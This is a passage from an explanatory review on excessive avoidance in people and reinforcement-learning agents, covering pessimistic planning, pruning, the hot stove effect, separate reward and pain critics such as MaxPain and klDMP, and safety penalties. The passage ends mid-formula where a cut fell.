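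The effect of fast punishment learning also depends on how the learner stores its values. For example, if an option brings +1 or −1 equally often, its true value is 0. A single critic that moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward the outcome after good surprises and a fifth of the way after bad ones will settle at about −0.33, so the learner will avoid an option that is neutral on average. If separate critics learned about reward at the slower rate and harm at the faster one, each would settle at about 0.5, and the difference would be the correct value of 0. Separating the critics therefore removes the bias in this case, though the harm estimate would fluctuate more than the reward estimate.

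A person who gives up a lot to avoid punishment may not be making a mistake. Someone who finds shocks unusually painful, for example, may be right to give up money to escape them. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, raise this problem for psychiatry by asking whether a patient is optimising a pathological goal or applying a bad rule of thumb to a normal one. The answer matters for treatment because a better estimate of the danger will help only the patient whose goals are normal.

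### Expecting to choose badly later

Even a learner that weighs harm correctly can avoid too much if it underestimates its ability to avoid harm later. In *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation*, Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020) observe that a danger you can avoid later poses little threat now. For example, cars can kill pedestrians, but people who expect to obey traffic signals gain little safety by staying indoors. Zorowitz and colleagues suggest that people with anxiety expect their later attempts at avoidance to fail.

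Planning methods usually assume that the agent will take the best available action at every later step. In the pessimistic version, the agent values each later state by a mixture of the best and the worst action there:

V(s) = w × (value of the best action) + (1 − w) × (value of the worst action)

An agent with w at 1 fully trusts itself to choose the best action later. Suppose a path ends at a cliff, where a fall is worth −10 and turning back is worth 0 from any point. With w at 1, every point on the path is worth 0, including the edge. With w at 0.5, and ignoring the discount, the edge is worth −5, the point before it −2.5, and the point before that −1.25. The agent still picks the better action at every point, so it never falls, and its fear of the path comes entirely from a false belief about what it will do later.

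This helps explain how avoidance could spread to places where an animal has never been hurt, as it did when Miyagami and colleagues' mice began turning back on the safe floor. A single critic can spread a threat's value to earlier states, but how far back depends on which later choices its updates are based on. Engineers sometimes use similar worst-case value updates deliberately to make an agent robust.

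Zorowitz and colleagues compare the model with several experiments. In one, people pump up a virtual balloon, and each pump earns money but raises the chance that the balloon will burst and wipe out the earnings. More anxious people cash out earlier, and so does the model as w falls. In another, a token game like the one Bach and colleagues used to study the hippocampus, people slow down as they have more to lose, especially if they are anxious. The model reproduces this too, once we add the assumption that people act more slowly when an action is less attractive.

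A strong dislike of losing would explain both of these results just as well. A game by Fung and colleagues tests this better because it varied how soon a virtual predator would attack. More anxious people fled earlier from slow predators, which gave them time for further decisions, but not from fast ones, which attacked at once. If they had minded being caught more than other people, they would probably have fled earlier from both.

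Most people prefer an option that gives them a further choice, even when the extra choice doesn't improve their winnings. This makes sense if they expect to choose well. The model also predicts that anxious people will have a weaker preference for further choices, or even prefer to have none, but Zorowitz and colleagues leave this for others to test.

If the theory is right, therapy may take a long time even when it corrects the underlying belief. The agent on the cliff path has stored a negative value for every point it fears, and it has to revise those values one by one. Zorowitz and colleagues also use the model to explain why anxiety often comes before depression. In their simulations, negative value gradually spreads until the agent expects no reward from anything and stops acting.

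### Plans cut short at a loss

People can't consider every possible plan. With two options at each step, there are 256 possible sequences of eight moves. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) investigated whether people save effort by pruning, which means they stop considering a plan as soon as they reach a large loss in it.

Forty-six healthy volunteers used two keys to move between six boxes on a screen. Each move won or lost a fixed number of points, and people had to find the sequence of two to eight moves that earned the most. Some moves brought a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 points, depending on the group, but a win of 140 points could follow.

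In the best-fitting model, people may stop thinking ahead at any step, and are more likely to stop after a large loss. If the probability of stopping after a large loss is 0.6, a person values a loss of 70 followed by a win of 140 at −70 + 0.4 × 140 = −14. The sequence is worth 70, but the person will turn it down for anything better than −14.

Pruning lost people no points in the group with losses of 140, because there was always an equally good route that avoided the loss. In the other groups it lost them points, yet they pruned about as much. Huys and colleagues therefore regard pruning as a Pavlovian response, one that stops a train of thought much as a threat stops movement. Adding pruning to their model also improved its fit, even after they allowed for people weighing losses more heavily than wins. Still, people often accepted a loss of 70 at the start of a short sequence to reach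 the win behind it, and did so less often when the same loss came deep in a long one.

There is much less evidence that pruning contributes to mental illness. Among these healthy volunteers, those with more symptoms of depression pruned more after large losses, but pruning was not significantly linked to neuroticism, an established risk factor for depression. In *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022) gave the task to 30 unmedicated depressed people and 31 healthy people. They expected the depressed group to prune less, on the theory that low serotonin weakens inhibition and lets more unpleasant thoughts through.

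The two groups pruned about equally. The data were nearly four times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one, which is moderate evidence for no difference. Among the depressed participants, pruning was also unrelated to the severity of depression or anxiety. Faulkner and colleagues point out that their patients had mild or moderate depression, and that they used only the loss of 140, the size at which pruning does the least damage. More severe cases, or losses at which pruning does more damage, might give a different result. For now, pruning is well established in healthy people, but it has not been well established as a cause of excessive avoidance in patients.

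Pruning and pessimism can lead to the same choice for different reasons. A person who prunes doesn't consider the win that comes after the loss, while a pessimist considers it but doubts they will manage to get it. To tell them apart, Zorowitz and colleagues suggest making the win larger, which should tempt a pessimist but have no effect on someone who stops thinking at the loss. But in the model Huys and colleagues fitted, people stop only some of the time, so a larger win would still affect them somewhat.

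### Dangers that nobody checks

A learner can also avoid too much even when it weighs harm, plans and updates its estimates correctly. Mark Twain remarked that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001) called this problem the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, and offered it as an explanation for caution that doesn't rely on traits such as risk aversion.

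The effect arises because a learner gets information only about the options it tries. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that a learner that overestimates an option will try it again and correct the error, while one that underestimates it will avoid it, so the error will remain.

Suppose 100 people decide each week whether to go to a party. A party is worth 5 if it goes well, which happens 60 per cent of the time, and −5 if it goes badly, so it is worth 1 on average. Staying at home is worth 0. Everyone starts with the correct estimate of 1, moves it halfway towards the outcome of each party they attend, and goes only while the estimate is above 0.

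After the first party, the 40 people who had a bad evening have an estimate of −2, and the other 60 have an estimate of 3. The average across all 100 is still 1, which is correct. But the 40 now stay at home and learn nothing more. Of the 60 who go to the second party, 24 have a bad evening and their estimates fall to −1, while the other 36 people's estimates rise to 4. The average falls to 0.4. After the third party it is about −0.14, and only about 22 people still want to go. If everyone had kept going, the average would have stayed at 1.

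If people learned more slowly, moving their estimate only a tenth of the way towards each outcome, one bad evening would lower it from 1 to 0.4, and they would go again. Fast learning from punishment therefore makes the trap more likely, so the faster learning that the meta-analysis found in patients could lead to lasting avoidance. Denrell also shows that the bias can appear even if people don't stop going completely. Someone who goes less often after a bad evening will gather less evidence against a low estimate than against a high one.

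Exposure therapy fits this explanation because it gives patients the experience they have been missing. But it would also help someone who weighed harm too heavily or expected to cope badly, so its success doesn't show which mechanism caused the avoidance.

Separate critics for reward and punishment could make excessive avoidance harder to unlearn. Mahajan and Seymour see an advantage in storing punishment separately, because later rewards, however large, can't overwrite a memory of harm. That protects an animal that lives among predators. But if someone was harmed at a party by a rare accident, a single critic's estimate might recover after one wonderful party, while a separate estimate of harm would fall only with repeated harmless evenings.

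### Injury and chronic pain

According to the fear-avoidance account of chronic pain, people who take pain as a sign of serious damage become afraid to move. They avoid activity, which leaves them weaker, more miserable and more sensitive to pain. People who are less afraid gradually return to normal activity and recover.

Avoidance can also keep a person from finding out that an injury has healed. Mahajan, Peter Dayan and Ben Seymour published a model of this problem in 2026. They treat injury as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent can't see its true state and must work with probabilities. A person with a sprained ankle doesn't know for certain whether it has healed, but can learn more by putting weight on it.

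Suppose the person thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the ankle is still injured. A step hurts 90 per cent of the time on an injured ankle and 20 per cent of the time on a healed one. After one painless step, the chance that the ankle is still injured falls to 33 per cent, and after a second it falls to 6 per cent. A person who never takes a step can judge only by how much time has passed.

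The model therefore explains why people and animals prod an injury even though it hurts. The pain is immediate, but the information may prevent a larger loss, either from walking on a damaged ankle or from resting a healthy one. Unlike the hot stove learner, this agent weighs the value of that information against the pain of getting it.

Avoidance becomes a problem when the agent gets too little information. Mahajan proposes that ordinary pain after an injury can become chronic in this way, because a person who keeps protecting a body part never learns that it has recovered. Unusual starting beliefs can also lead to excessive avoidance. Someone who begins 99 per cent sure that the ankle is injured will still be about 93 per cent sure after the same painless step, and may see little point in taking another.

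The injury model complements the fear-avoidance account by describing mathematically how missing information can sustain avoidance. Its results come from simulations, so they show that chronic pain can develop this way, but not how often it does in patients. A team led by Mancini, which included Mahajan, also reported in 2025 that people with chronic pain and fatigue were more sensitive to punishment, in both their behaviour and their brain activity. A patient could both lack information and be more sensitive to punishment, since someone who finds pain worse has more reason not to test the ankle.

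Protecting an injury also competes with other needs. Mahajan and Seymour describe work by Goldstein and colleagues in which hunger and thirst suppressed lasting pain through a group of neurons in the brainstem. An animal with an injured leg can therefore look for food when it needs to, and may learn in the process that the leg works.

### Signs of the same faults in an artificial agent

An artificial agent could develop any of these faults, and a tester could look for them without assuming that the agent feels fear. The tester should first check that the avoidance is excessive, because an agent should stay away from something truly dangerous. One way is to block the avoidance in simulation and compare the extra reward with the extra harm.

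The tests in the table can then help find the cause. Testers have an advantage over clinicians because they can run each test on a fresh copy of the same agent. Several faults may still occur together, and an agent that learns too quickly from harm is especially likely to stop gathering information.

| Possible fault | Test | Behaviour that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm weighs too heavily | Offer a single choice with a known risk, and raise the reward step by step | The agent accepts the risk only when the reward far exceeds the harm, as the designer values it |
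| Harm changes estimates too quickly | Cause one rare harm, then force the agent to try the option many times without harm | The agent turns sharply against the option after one bad result |
| Pessimism about later choices | Compare a danger that the agent can avoid later with one it must deal with now | The agent keeps far away from the avoidable danger but chooses normally when the danger is immediate |
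| Plans stop at a loss | Increase the reward that follows a large early loss | The agent hardly responds, although it chooses well when no plan contains a large loss |
| Missing information | Remove the danger, then make the agent try the option several times | The agent avoids the option indefinitely when left alone, but returns to it after the forced trials |
| A habit that outlasts the prediction of harm | Remove the danger and read the critic's estimate | The agent keeps avoiding after the predicted harm has fallen to zero |
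| A fixed withdrawal reflex | Arrange for withdrawal itself to cause the harm | The agent keeps withdrawing, even after long training |

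## What separating reward from cost changes mathematically

An agent with separate critics for reward and harm may behave exactly like an agent with one critic, or quite differently, depending mostly on the future behavior assumed in each critic's estimates.

### When the split changes nothing

Suppose the agent's policy is fixed, so its chances of taking each action in each state never change. A single critic learns from the reward minus the harm at each step. The average of a difference equals the difference of the averages, which means that

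V(s) = V⁺(s) − V⁻(s)

where V⁺ is the value that a separate reward critic would learn and V⁻ is the value that a separate harm critic would learn. The equation holds however unpredictable the world is, and even if reward and harm always arrive together, because both critics average over the same possible futures. If the designer counts each unit of harm w times, the single value is V⁺ − wV⁻. This is why splitting the rat's critic at the edge of the grid still gave a net value of 2.15.

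The two critics don't need the same discount factor. A shock of 8 that is ten steps away counts for 2.8 now if γ is 0.9, but 7.2 if γ is 0.99. A designer who wants an agent to look further ahead for danger than for food can therefore give the harm critic a higher γ. A single critic with one discount factor can't treat the two differently in this way.

### When each critic assumes its own favourite action

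Agents change their policies as they learn, and many methods estimate what the best policy would earn rather than the current one. The best known is Q-learning. Its critic stores a score Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, and moves that score towards

r + γ × (the highest score of any action in the next state)

A single critic gives the highest score to the action with the best balance of reward and harm. With two critics, the reward estimate may be calculated as if the agent will next take the most rewarding action, and the harm estimate as if it will take the least harmful one.

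Suppose an agent can take action A or action B. B gives a reward of 3 and no pain. A leads to a second choice, between a reward of 10 with a pain of 12 and a reward of 2 with no pain. Ignoring the discount, a single critic values the two options in the second choice at −2 and 2. It therefore values A at 2 and B at 3, so the agent picks B.

Two critics overvalue A when each one's values are calculated as if the agent's later choices served only that critic's objective. The reward critic assigns A a value of 10, because the agent could take the large reward, and the pain critic assigns it 0, because the agent could avoid the pain. The combined score for A is 10, so the agent picks it, although no choice brings both the large reward and no pain.

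The mistake does little harm here. At the second choice, no later actions remain, so the critics score the options correctly and the agent takes the one worth 2. But suppose the gentler option also brought a pain of 4. Both options would then be worth −2, but the critics would still value A at 10 − 4 = 6, and after choosing A the agent would end up with −2 whichever option it took.

The error always goes in the same direction:

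the best value of (reward − pain) ≤ the best reward − the least pain

The two sides are equal only if one action is best for both critics. Self-interested critics therefore overestimate value whenever reward and safety conflict, which is when an agent most needs caution.

### When the pain critic assumes the worst

A designer can remove this optimism by making the pain critic assume that the agent will later take the most painful action. *Parallel reward and punishment control in humans and robots*, which introduced the MaxPain algorithm, argues that best-case predictions don't always produce the safest behaviour. MaxPain therefore learns worst-case predictions of pain alongside ordinary predictions of reward, then scales and combines them. With equal weights, A now scores 10 − 12 = −2, and the agent correctly picks B.

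But suppose the second choice is between a reward of 10 with no pain and no reward with a pain of 12. A single critic values A at 10, since the agent can take the reward. The worst-case pain critic still predicts a pain of 12, so A still scores −2 and the agent chooses B. It gives up 7 units of reward to avoid a pain that it could have avoided even after choosing A.

This is excessive avoidance, and it resembles the pessimism in Zorowitz and colleagues' model, where an agent avoids a cliff path because it expects to choose badly later. That model has only one critic, so the avoidance comes from the pessimism rather than the split. But the split does add an inconsistency, because the score combines a reward prediction based on good future choices with a pain prediction based on bad ones.

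Giving pain a lower weight doesn't solve the problem. With weight w, A scores 10 − 12w, which beats B if w is below about 0.58. But an action that immediately brought a reward of 10 and a pain of 12 would get the same score. Any weight low enough for the agent to choose A, where the pain is avoidable, also makes it accept the unavoidable pain.

Worst-case predictions make more sense when the agent doesn't control its later actions. An agent that is still learning tries some actions at random, so it might take the painful option. The same is true if somebody else makes the second choice.

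### Critics that predict the whole agent's choice

Both errors disappear if the critics predict what the agent as a whole will do. In 2003 Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars proposed Q-decomposition, in which several learners, each with its own reward, send their scores for every action to an arbitrator, which picks the action with the highest total. If each learner uses Q-learning, the agent can make the first mistake described above. Russell and Zimdars showed that the agent can reach the best overall policy if each learner instead uses Sarsa, which updates scores using the action the agent actually takes next.

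In the task with the painful prize, the arbitrator takes the painless reward of 2 at the second choice. Sarsa critics therefore learn that A leads to a reward of 2 and no pain, and the agent picks B.

In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) call such learners advisors and compare three assumptions they can make about the agent's next action. An egocentric advisor assumes the agent will take the action that the advisor itself scores highest, an agnostic advisor assumes a random action, and an empathic advisor assumes the action with the highest combined score. They prove that empathic advisors produce the best overall policy if each one observes the full state.

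The table applies these assumptions and the worst-case pain critic to the two tasks. The agent should pick A only if it is worth more than B, which is worth 3.

| Assumption about the second choice | Value of A when the large reward brings pain | Value of A when the pain is avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| Single critic, best balance | 2 | 10 |
| Each critic's favourite (egocentric) | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − 0 = 10 |
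| Best reward, worst pain | 10 − 12 = −2 | 10 − 12 = −2 |
| Random action (agnostic) | 6 − 6 = 0 | 5 − 6 = −1 |
| The whole agent's choice (empathic) | 2 − 0 = 2 | 10 − 0 = 10 |

Egocentric critics give A the same value in both tasks, and so do critics that combine the best reward with the worst pain. Both kinds preserve the extremes of reward and pain but not which reward comes with which pain. Here, that pairing matters more for choosing well than the information a single total loses, which is whether a crossing is dangerous or trivial.

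Egocentric advisors can also make an agent wait forever. Suppose the agent can reach either of two goals in one step, each goal is worth 1, and the task ends when the agent reaches one. Going to a goal scores 1. Each advisor's score for waiting assumes that the agent will go to that advisor's goal on the next step, so with γ at 0.9 the two scores add up to 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. The agent therefore waits, and the same calculation makes it wait again on every later step.

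Laroche and colleagues saw this happen in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Pac-Man. The agent earned 1 for each fruit and lost 10 if it touched one of two ghosts, which moved at random. Each possible fruit position had its own advisor. With egocentric advisors and γ at 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. Lowering γ to 0.4 produced nearly optimal play but made the agent short-sighted. When the experimenters added noise to the rewards, empathic advisors did better than these short-sighted ones, even with 100 times the noise variance.

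The agnostic agent rarely ate all the fruit because it valued places near ghosts as if it might wander into them. The empathic agent played almost optimally, but it couldn't reliably collect the last few fruits because the predicted harm from the ghosts outweighed the fruits' value, even when the ghosts were far away. The proof didn't apply in this game because each advisor observed only part of the state. So critics built on the right assumption can still make an agent avoid too much if they have too little information to predict its choices.

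### Combining values when priorities change

With separate critics, the weight on pain can change without the agent relearning everything. This is useful because a starving animal, for example, should accept more pain for food. But Sarsa critics learn only about the policy the agent has been following. In the task with the painful prize, they store a reward of 2 and no pain for A. If the weight on pain then falls by half, the painful option becomes worth 10 − 6 = 4, which makes A better than B. The stored estimates still put A at 2, so the agent keeps picking B until it happens to try A again.

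*Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2025) shows a similar problem in simulations of an animal that wants two kinds of juice. When priorities shift, a Sarsa agent's estimate for one juice becomes inaccurate while the agent pursues the other. Q-learning avoids this, but its separately learned values add up to the wrong totals. In the paper's two-step task, with both juices equally important, going left is worth 3.5 and going right 4.5, but the learned values add up to 5 for each, so the agent chooses at random.

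They replace the highest score in Q-learning with a soft maximum:

V(s) = τ log Σ π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

Here π₀(a|s) is the chance of taking action a under a default policy, such as acting at random or out of habit, and the sum covers all the actions. τ sets the size of the agent's penalty for departing from the default policy. The formula gives nearly the highest score when τ is close to 0, and the average score under the default policy when τ is very large.

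Values that critics learn separately in this way can combine exactly:

Q(s, a) = τ log Σ wᵢ exp(Qᵢ(s, a)/τ)

For this to work, all the critics must use the same τ and the same default policy, and the weights wᵢ must be non-negative and add up to 1. The problem must also belong to a restricted class called linearly solvable. Finally, the agent's overall reward must itself be a soft maximum of the separate rewards:

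r = τ log Σ wᵢ exp(rᵢ/τ)

Mahajan tested critics of this kind in a simulated four-room maze with three goals, where the goal that mattered changed every 1,000 episodes. These critics collected more reward than the Sarsa critics. But the only harm in the maze was a tiny penalty for each step. The condition on the overall reward is also awkward for safety.

A soft maximum depends mostly on its largest input, so it suits an animal that would be happy with either juice, but not one that wants food without pain. With τ at 1 and equal weights, a reward of 10 and a pain of 12 (entered as −12) combine to about 9.3, while a reward of 3 with no pain combines to about 2.4. An agent that optimised this combined reward would nearly always accept the pain. Mahajan and Seymour acknowledge that their formula optimises something other than a weighted sum. Adding the soft values is also possible, but they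 describe the result as only near-optimal. Their exact result therefore doesn't show how to maximise reward minus harm.

### The case for one penalty

A single critic has none of these problems with combining values, which is a reason to keep one and choose the penalty for harm carefully. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, argue for this approach. They look for the mildest penalty on unsafe states that makes the agent's best policy as safe as possible, whatever the other rewards are. Their formula is

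penalty = (R_min − R_max) × D / C

or R_min itself, if that is lower. R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards available at a step. D is the longest time, on average, that any policy takes to finish the task from any state. C measures how much control the agent has, using the smallest difference that a change of policy can make to its chance of finishing safely. It is 1 when actions fully determine the outcome and approaches 0 as chance takes over.

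Suppose rewards range from 0 to 10, the task takes at most two steps, and C is 1. The penalty is then −20, which cancels out the largest total reward the agent could get. If C is 0.1, the penalty is −200. A policy that lowers the probability of the penalty by 0.1 then reduces the average penalty by 20, so again no reward can outweigh that reduction.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that any harsher penalty makes the best policy safe in this sense. They also state that any milder penalty makes it unsafe. This can't be true of every task, because an agent that earns 1 at the goal and 0 in a pool of lava will go to the goal without any penalty.

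An agent rarely knows D or C in advance, so it bases the penalty on the highest and lowest values its critic has estimated so far. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without touching hazards. They compared it with an ordinary learner and two constrained methods, one of which uses a Lagrange multiplier to adjust the weight on harm during training. The constrained methods had a cost limit of zero, yet they hit hazards fairly often, as the ordinary learner did. The agent with the learned penalty failed far less often but earned less reward.

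This is good evidence that an agent can become safer without a separate cost critic. However, touching a hazard ended the episode, which suits a single large penalty better than a running limit on cost. Nangue Tasse and colleagues note that their method works only for unsafe states that end the task. The method also treats all such states as equally bad, and the resulting policies are very averse to risk, so the agent may take long detours around hazards.

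### Harms that reward should not buy

A penalty still puts a price on harm, and some people think that no reward should buy certain harms. Whether a single reward can express such a view depends on what the reward hypothesis requires. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, prove that the hypothesis holds if and only if a set of preferences meets five conditions:

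- **Completeness:** for any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
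- **Temporal indifference:** adding the same event to the start of two histories only scales the difference between them, by a discount that depends on the event.

Absolute priority for avoiding a harm violates continuity. Suppose a pellet is worth 10, getting nothing is worth 0, and a crippling injury is worth −10,000. The agent should then prefer a gamble between the pellet and the injury to getting nothing whenever the chance of injury is below 1 in 1,001. A larger penalty lowers this threshold but never brings it to zero. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about lexicographic orderings, which compare options on the most important goal first and use the next goal only to break ties.

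Nangue Tasse and colleagues' single penalty can outweigh every reward because a small, fixed task has a smallest possible difference in risk, C. As C shrinks towards 0, the penalty needed grows without limit. In the open world, a little more care can nearly always lower the risk slightly, so a single penalty is a much poorer substitute for absolute priority.

But people rarely want absolute priority. A rat that put avoiding shocks above everything else would give up any amount of food for the slightest reduction in the chance of a shock. More plausibly, harm becomes harder to justify as it grows, and a fixed weight per unit of harm can't capture that either. Vamplew and colleagues point out that some reasonable compromises are not the best choice under any fixed weight.

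For example, suppose an agent can earn 10 with 10 units of harm, 4 with 5 units, or nothing with none. At a price of w per unit, the compromise scores 4 − 5w. It beats the harmful option only if w is above 1.2, and it beats doing nothing only if w is below 0.8, so no price selects it. A limit of 5 units on every run does. (A limit on the average would not, because alternating between the extremes earns 5 with the same average harm.)

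The compromise can still get the highest score on a single scale if the penalty rises with the square of the harm. With a penalty of 0.1 times the square, the three options score 0, 1.5 and 0. But each shock then lowers the score by more than the last, so the agent has to remember how many it has had. Bowling and colleagues' fifth condition rules out this kind of dependence on the past. Without that condition, a suitable reward still exists, but it may depend on the agent's entire history. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that rewards without such memory can't express every task, and gives efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward for a given task or determine that none exists.

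*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises a different concern, that a single reward can't represent goals that people can't compare or measure on a common scale. An agent with two critics still faces this difficulty, because it must choose between the reward and the harm when it acts, but its designer can postpone the decision about how to weigh them or change it later.

Vamplew and colleagues were replying to Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, who argued in a 2021 paper that maximising a single reward is enough to produce intelligence. Silver and colleagues accept that agents have several objectives, but think one reward can represent a weighted combination of them. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a separate score for each objective would also make agents easier to oversee. An agent could explain which trade-off led to a decision, or hand the decision to a person when the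 trade-off was unfamiliar. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production.

A designer can get such explanations from an agent trained on a single score by adding separate critics for reward and harm. This works because, for a fixed policy, the separate values add up exactly to the value of the single score. The critics would estimate the harm expected from the agent's current policy without affecting its choices.

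## Brain-inspired agents and robots in simulation

In 2017 Elfwing and Seymour introduced MaxPain, an algorithm in which separate predictions of reward and pain both guide the agent's choices. A critic that only explains those choices can't make them safer. Other researchers have since extended MaxPain to robots, and Seymour later worked on a model in which fear acts as a reflex instead.

Engineers had separated reward and punishment signals before MaxPain, which was new in giving punishment its own learning rule. Okada (2004), in *Real World Robot Navigation by Two Dimensional Evaluation Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a robot that receives rewards and punishments as one number may face a trade-off between exploring and using what it already knows.

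### Learning what not to do

MaxPain splits each outcome into a reward r and a pain p, neither of which is ever negative. It learns a reward score Q for every action by ordinary Q-learning. It also learns a pain score P, which moves a little at a time towards a matching target:

P(s, a) → p + γ × (the highest P of any action in the next state)

The action with the highest P is the most painful one, so P is a worst-case prediction. The algorithm then scales the two scores and combines them, using a mixing weight w between 0 and 1:

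score = wQ − (1 − w)P

Suppose a robot is beside a wall, where one of its four moves would hit the wall and cause a pain of 1, and the other three are harmless. A critic that assumes the robot will make the least painful move predicts no pain, just as it does in the middle of the room. A worst-case critic, which assumes the most painful move, predicts a pain of 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, it predicts 0.9 from one step further away and 0.81 from two steps further away. The robot therefore learns to keep its distance from walls, which is useful while it still makes many moves at random.

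Elfwing and Seymour tested MaxPain in a grid world and in a delayed version of the mountain car problem, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. *Parallel reward and punishment control in humans and robots* reports that MaxPain substantially improved early exploration and learning, and made behaviour much safer. These gains must come from the pessimistic rule for pain and the freedom to weight pain separately. Separation alone isn't enough, because two critics that predict what the agent will actually do add up to the same score as one. The pessimism can also reduce reward, as it did by 7 units in the earlier example.

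Jiexin Wang, Elfwing and Eiji Uchibe then built Deep MaxPain, which uses neural networks so that a robot can learn from camera images. It turns one set of scores into a policy that seeks reward and the other into a policy that avoids pain, and mixes the two policies. According to a project report in KAKEN, a Japanese database of research grants, the method learned more robust policies on a real mobile robot than a method that simply separated the rewards.

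In Deep MaxPain, the designer can fix the mixing weight or let it change with the relative strength of the two predictions. Ananth (2024), in *Integrating Neural Pathways for Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, objects that a fixed setting still determines how much pain counts, whereas people weigh pain against reward differently depending on past events. Ananth proposes a neural network that would learn the weighting from such events, but has no results for it yet.

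### Softer predictions of pain

A strict worst-case rule gives the same prediction whether one of four moves is painful or all four are. In *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy*, Wang and Uchibe (2024) replace this rule with the soft maximum described earlier, with η in place of 1/τ and all actions equally likely by default. They call the resulting algorithm softDMP. Raising η moves the prediction from the average pain towards the worst case. For the robot beside the wall, the average is 0.25, the worst case is 1, and setting η to 5 gives about 0.73. In two small test problems, they found that predictions closer to the worst case passed information about punishment back to earlier states effectively, while predictions based on the average or the best case did not.

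Deep MaxPain also had trouble collecting data. The pain critic has to learn what the most painful actions lead to, but the robot avoids those actions, so it gathers little experience of them. SoftDMP splits past experience into two stores. Moves that a pain-seeking policy would have been likely to make go into one store, which is used to train the pain critic, and the rest go into the other. The robot can then replay its few collisions more often without colliding again. In simulated mazes, this worked better than a single store.

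### Policies that guide each other

softDMP combines the two policies only when the robot chooses a move. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Uchibe, 2026) introduces klDMP, an algorithm in which the policies also influence each other during learning. Each policy acts as the other's prior, the default it follows unless its own predictions favor a different move.

Each side loses points for departing from its prior. The penalty is 1/η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The best reward-seeking policy under this penalty is

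π⁺(a) ∝ π_avoid(a) × exp(ηQ(a))

and the matching pain-avoiding policy is

π_avoid(a) ∝ π⁺(a) × exp(−ηP(a))

where ∝ means that the results have to be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a robot can take a shortcut past some obstacles, with a reward score of 1, or a detour with a score of 0.8. With η at 10 and a prior that favours neither route, the reward-seeking policy takes the shortcut 88 per cent of the time. If the prior is instead the pain-avoiding policy, which takes the detour 90 per cent of the time, the figure falls to 45 per cent. Lowering η to 5 reduces this further to 23 per cent, because a smaller η increases the penalty and keeps the two policies closer together.

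The pain critic also weights each action by the probability that the reward-seeking policy assigns to it, though it still leans towards the worst case. This could remove some needless fear. In the earlier example of an avoidable pain of 12, a strict worst-case critic predicts 12. If the reward-seeking policy picks the painless option 99 per cent of the time and η is 0.1, the klDMP formula predicts only about 0.2. With η at 1 it predicts about 7.4, so the benefit depends heavily on tight coupling (a small η).

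But the reward-seeking policy may be wrong, especially early in training. If it gives a dangerous move almost no probability, the pain critic learns almost nothing about that danger. The policies also reinforce each other's early mistakes, because each round's result becomes the next round's prior. If every round doubles the odds in favour of one move, ten rounds multiply them by 1,024.

### What happened in the mazes

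Wang and Uchibe saw this failure in a grid world with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.1 for each collision. The policies quickly settled on a few moves, information about punishment stopped spreading, and the agent took shortcuts with too little regard for collisions. Overconfidence made the agent reckless rather than timid, even though the algorithm has a separate system for pain.

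Their remedy is to mix each prior with a policy that picks every action equally often. With four actions and a 30 per cent share for this random policy, every action has a prior probability of at least 7.5 per cent. Agents balanced speed and safety better with random shares of 30 and 60 per cent, particularly when the policies were tightly coupled.

Tight coupling also caused problems in a larger maze with three rooms. Agents that learned without stored experience, or from one shared store, often reverted to shortcuts. Separate stores prevented this by preserving the examples of collisions that the pain critic needed.

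The final tests used a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner, in three mazes. The robot earned 5 points for reaching the goal and lost 0.5 for each collision. Wang and Uchibe compared klDMP with softDMP and two methods that use a single critic, and averaged five training runs for each. All four learned to reach the goal.

DQN, the standard single-critic method, took the longest routes and collided most. Soft Q-learning, the other single-critic method, collided much less but moved conservatively and took longer routes than the split methods. SoftDMP reduced collisions quickly in early training, but its collision rate varied more in the three-room maze. The new algorithm learned slightly more slowly at first, then kept its collision rate steadier while taking routes of competitive length.

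The comparison moderately supports the idea that the two systems should interact during learning. However, Wang and Uchibe tuned klDMP's settings for this study, while the other methods kept the best settings from earlier studies. The chosen mixture was also 60 per cent random, which dilutes the guidance the policies give each other. More importantly for the question of whether to split reward and punishment, they didn't test a single critic with a larger penalty for collisions, which might have achieved the same balance.

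Soft Q-learning also shows that a robot can become cautious without a separate pain system. The version in these tests values each place by averaging over all the moves available there, good and bad. The agnostic agent in Pac-Boy did the same.

### Fear as a reflex

MaxPain copies the brain's separate predictions but not its reflexes. Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, model both. Their agent has an ordinary instrumental learner, whose single score Q already includes rewards and punishments. Alongside it, a Pavlovian fear system learns the discounted future pain to expect from each state, written F(s), just as the rat's harm critic did. This estimate makes the agent more likely to withdraw. With ω for the weight on fear, the strengths of the possible actions are

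strength of withdrawing = (1 − ω)Q(withdraw) + ωF(s)

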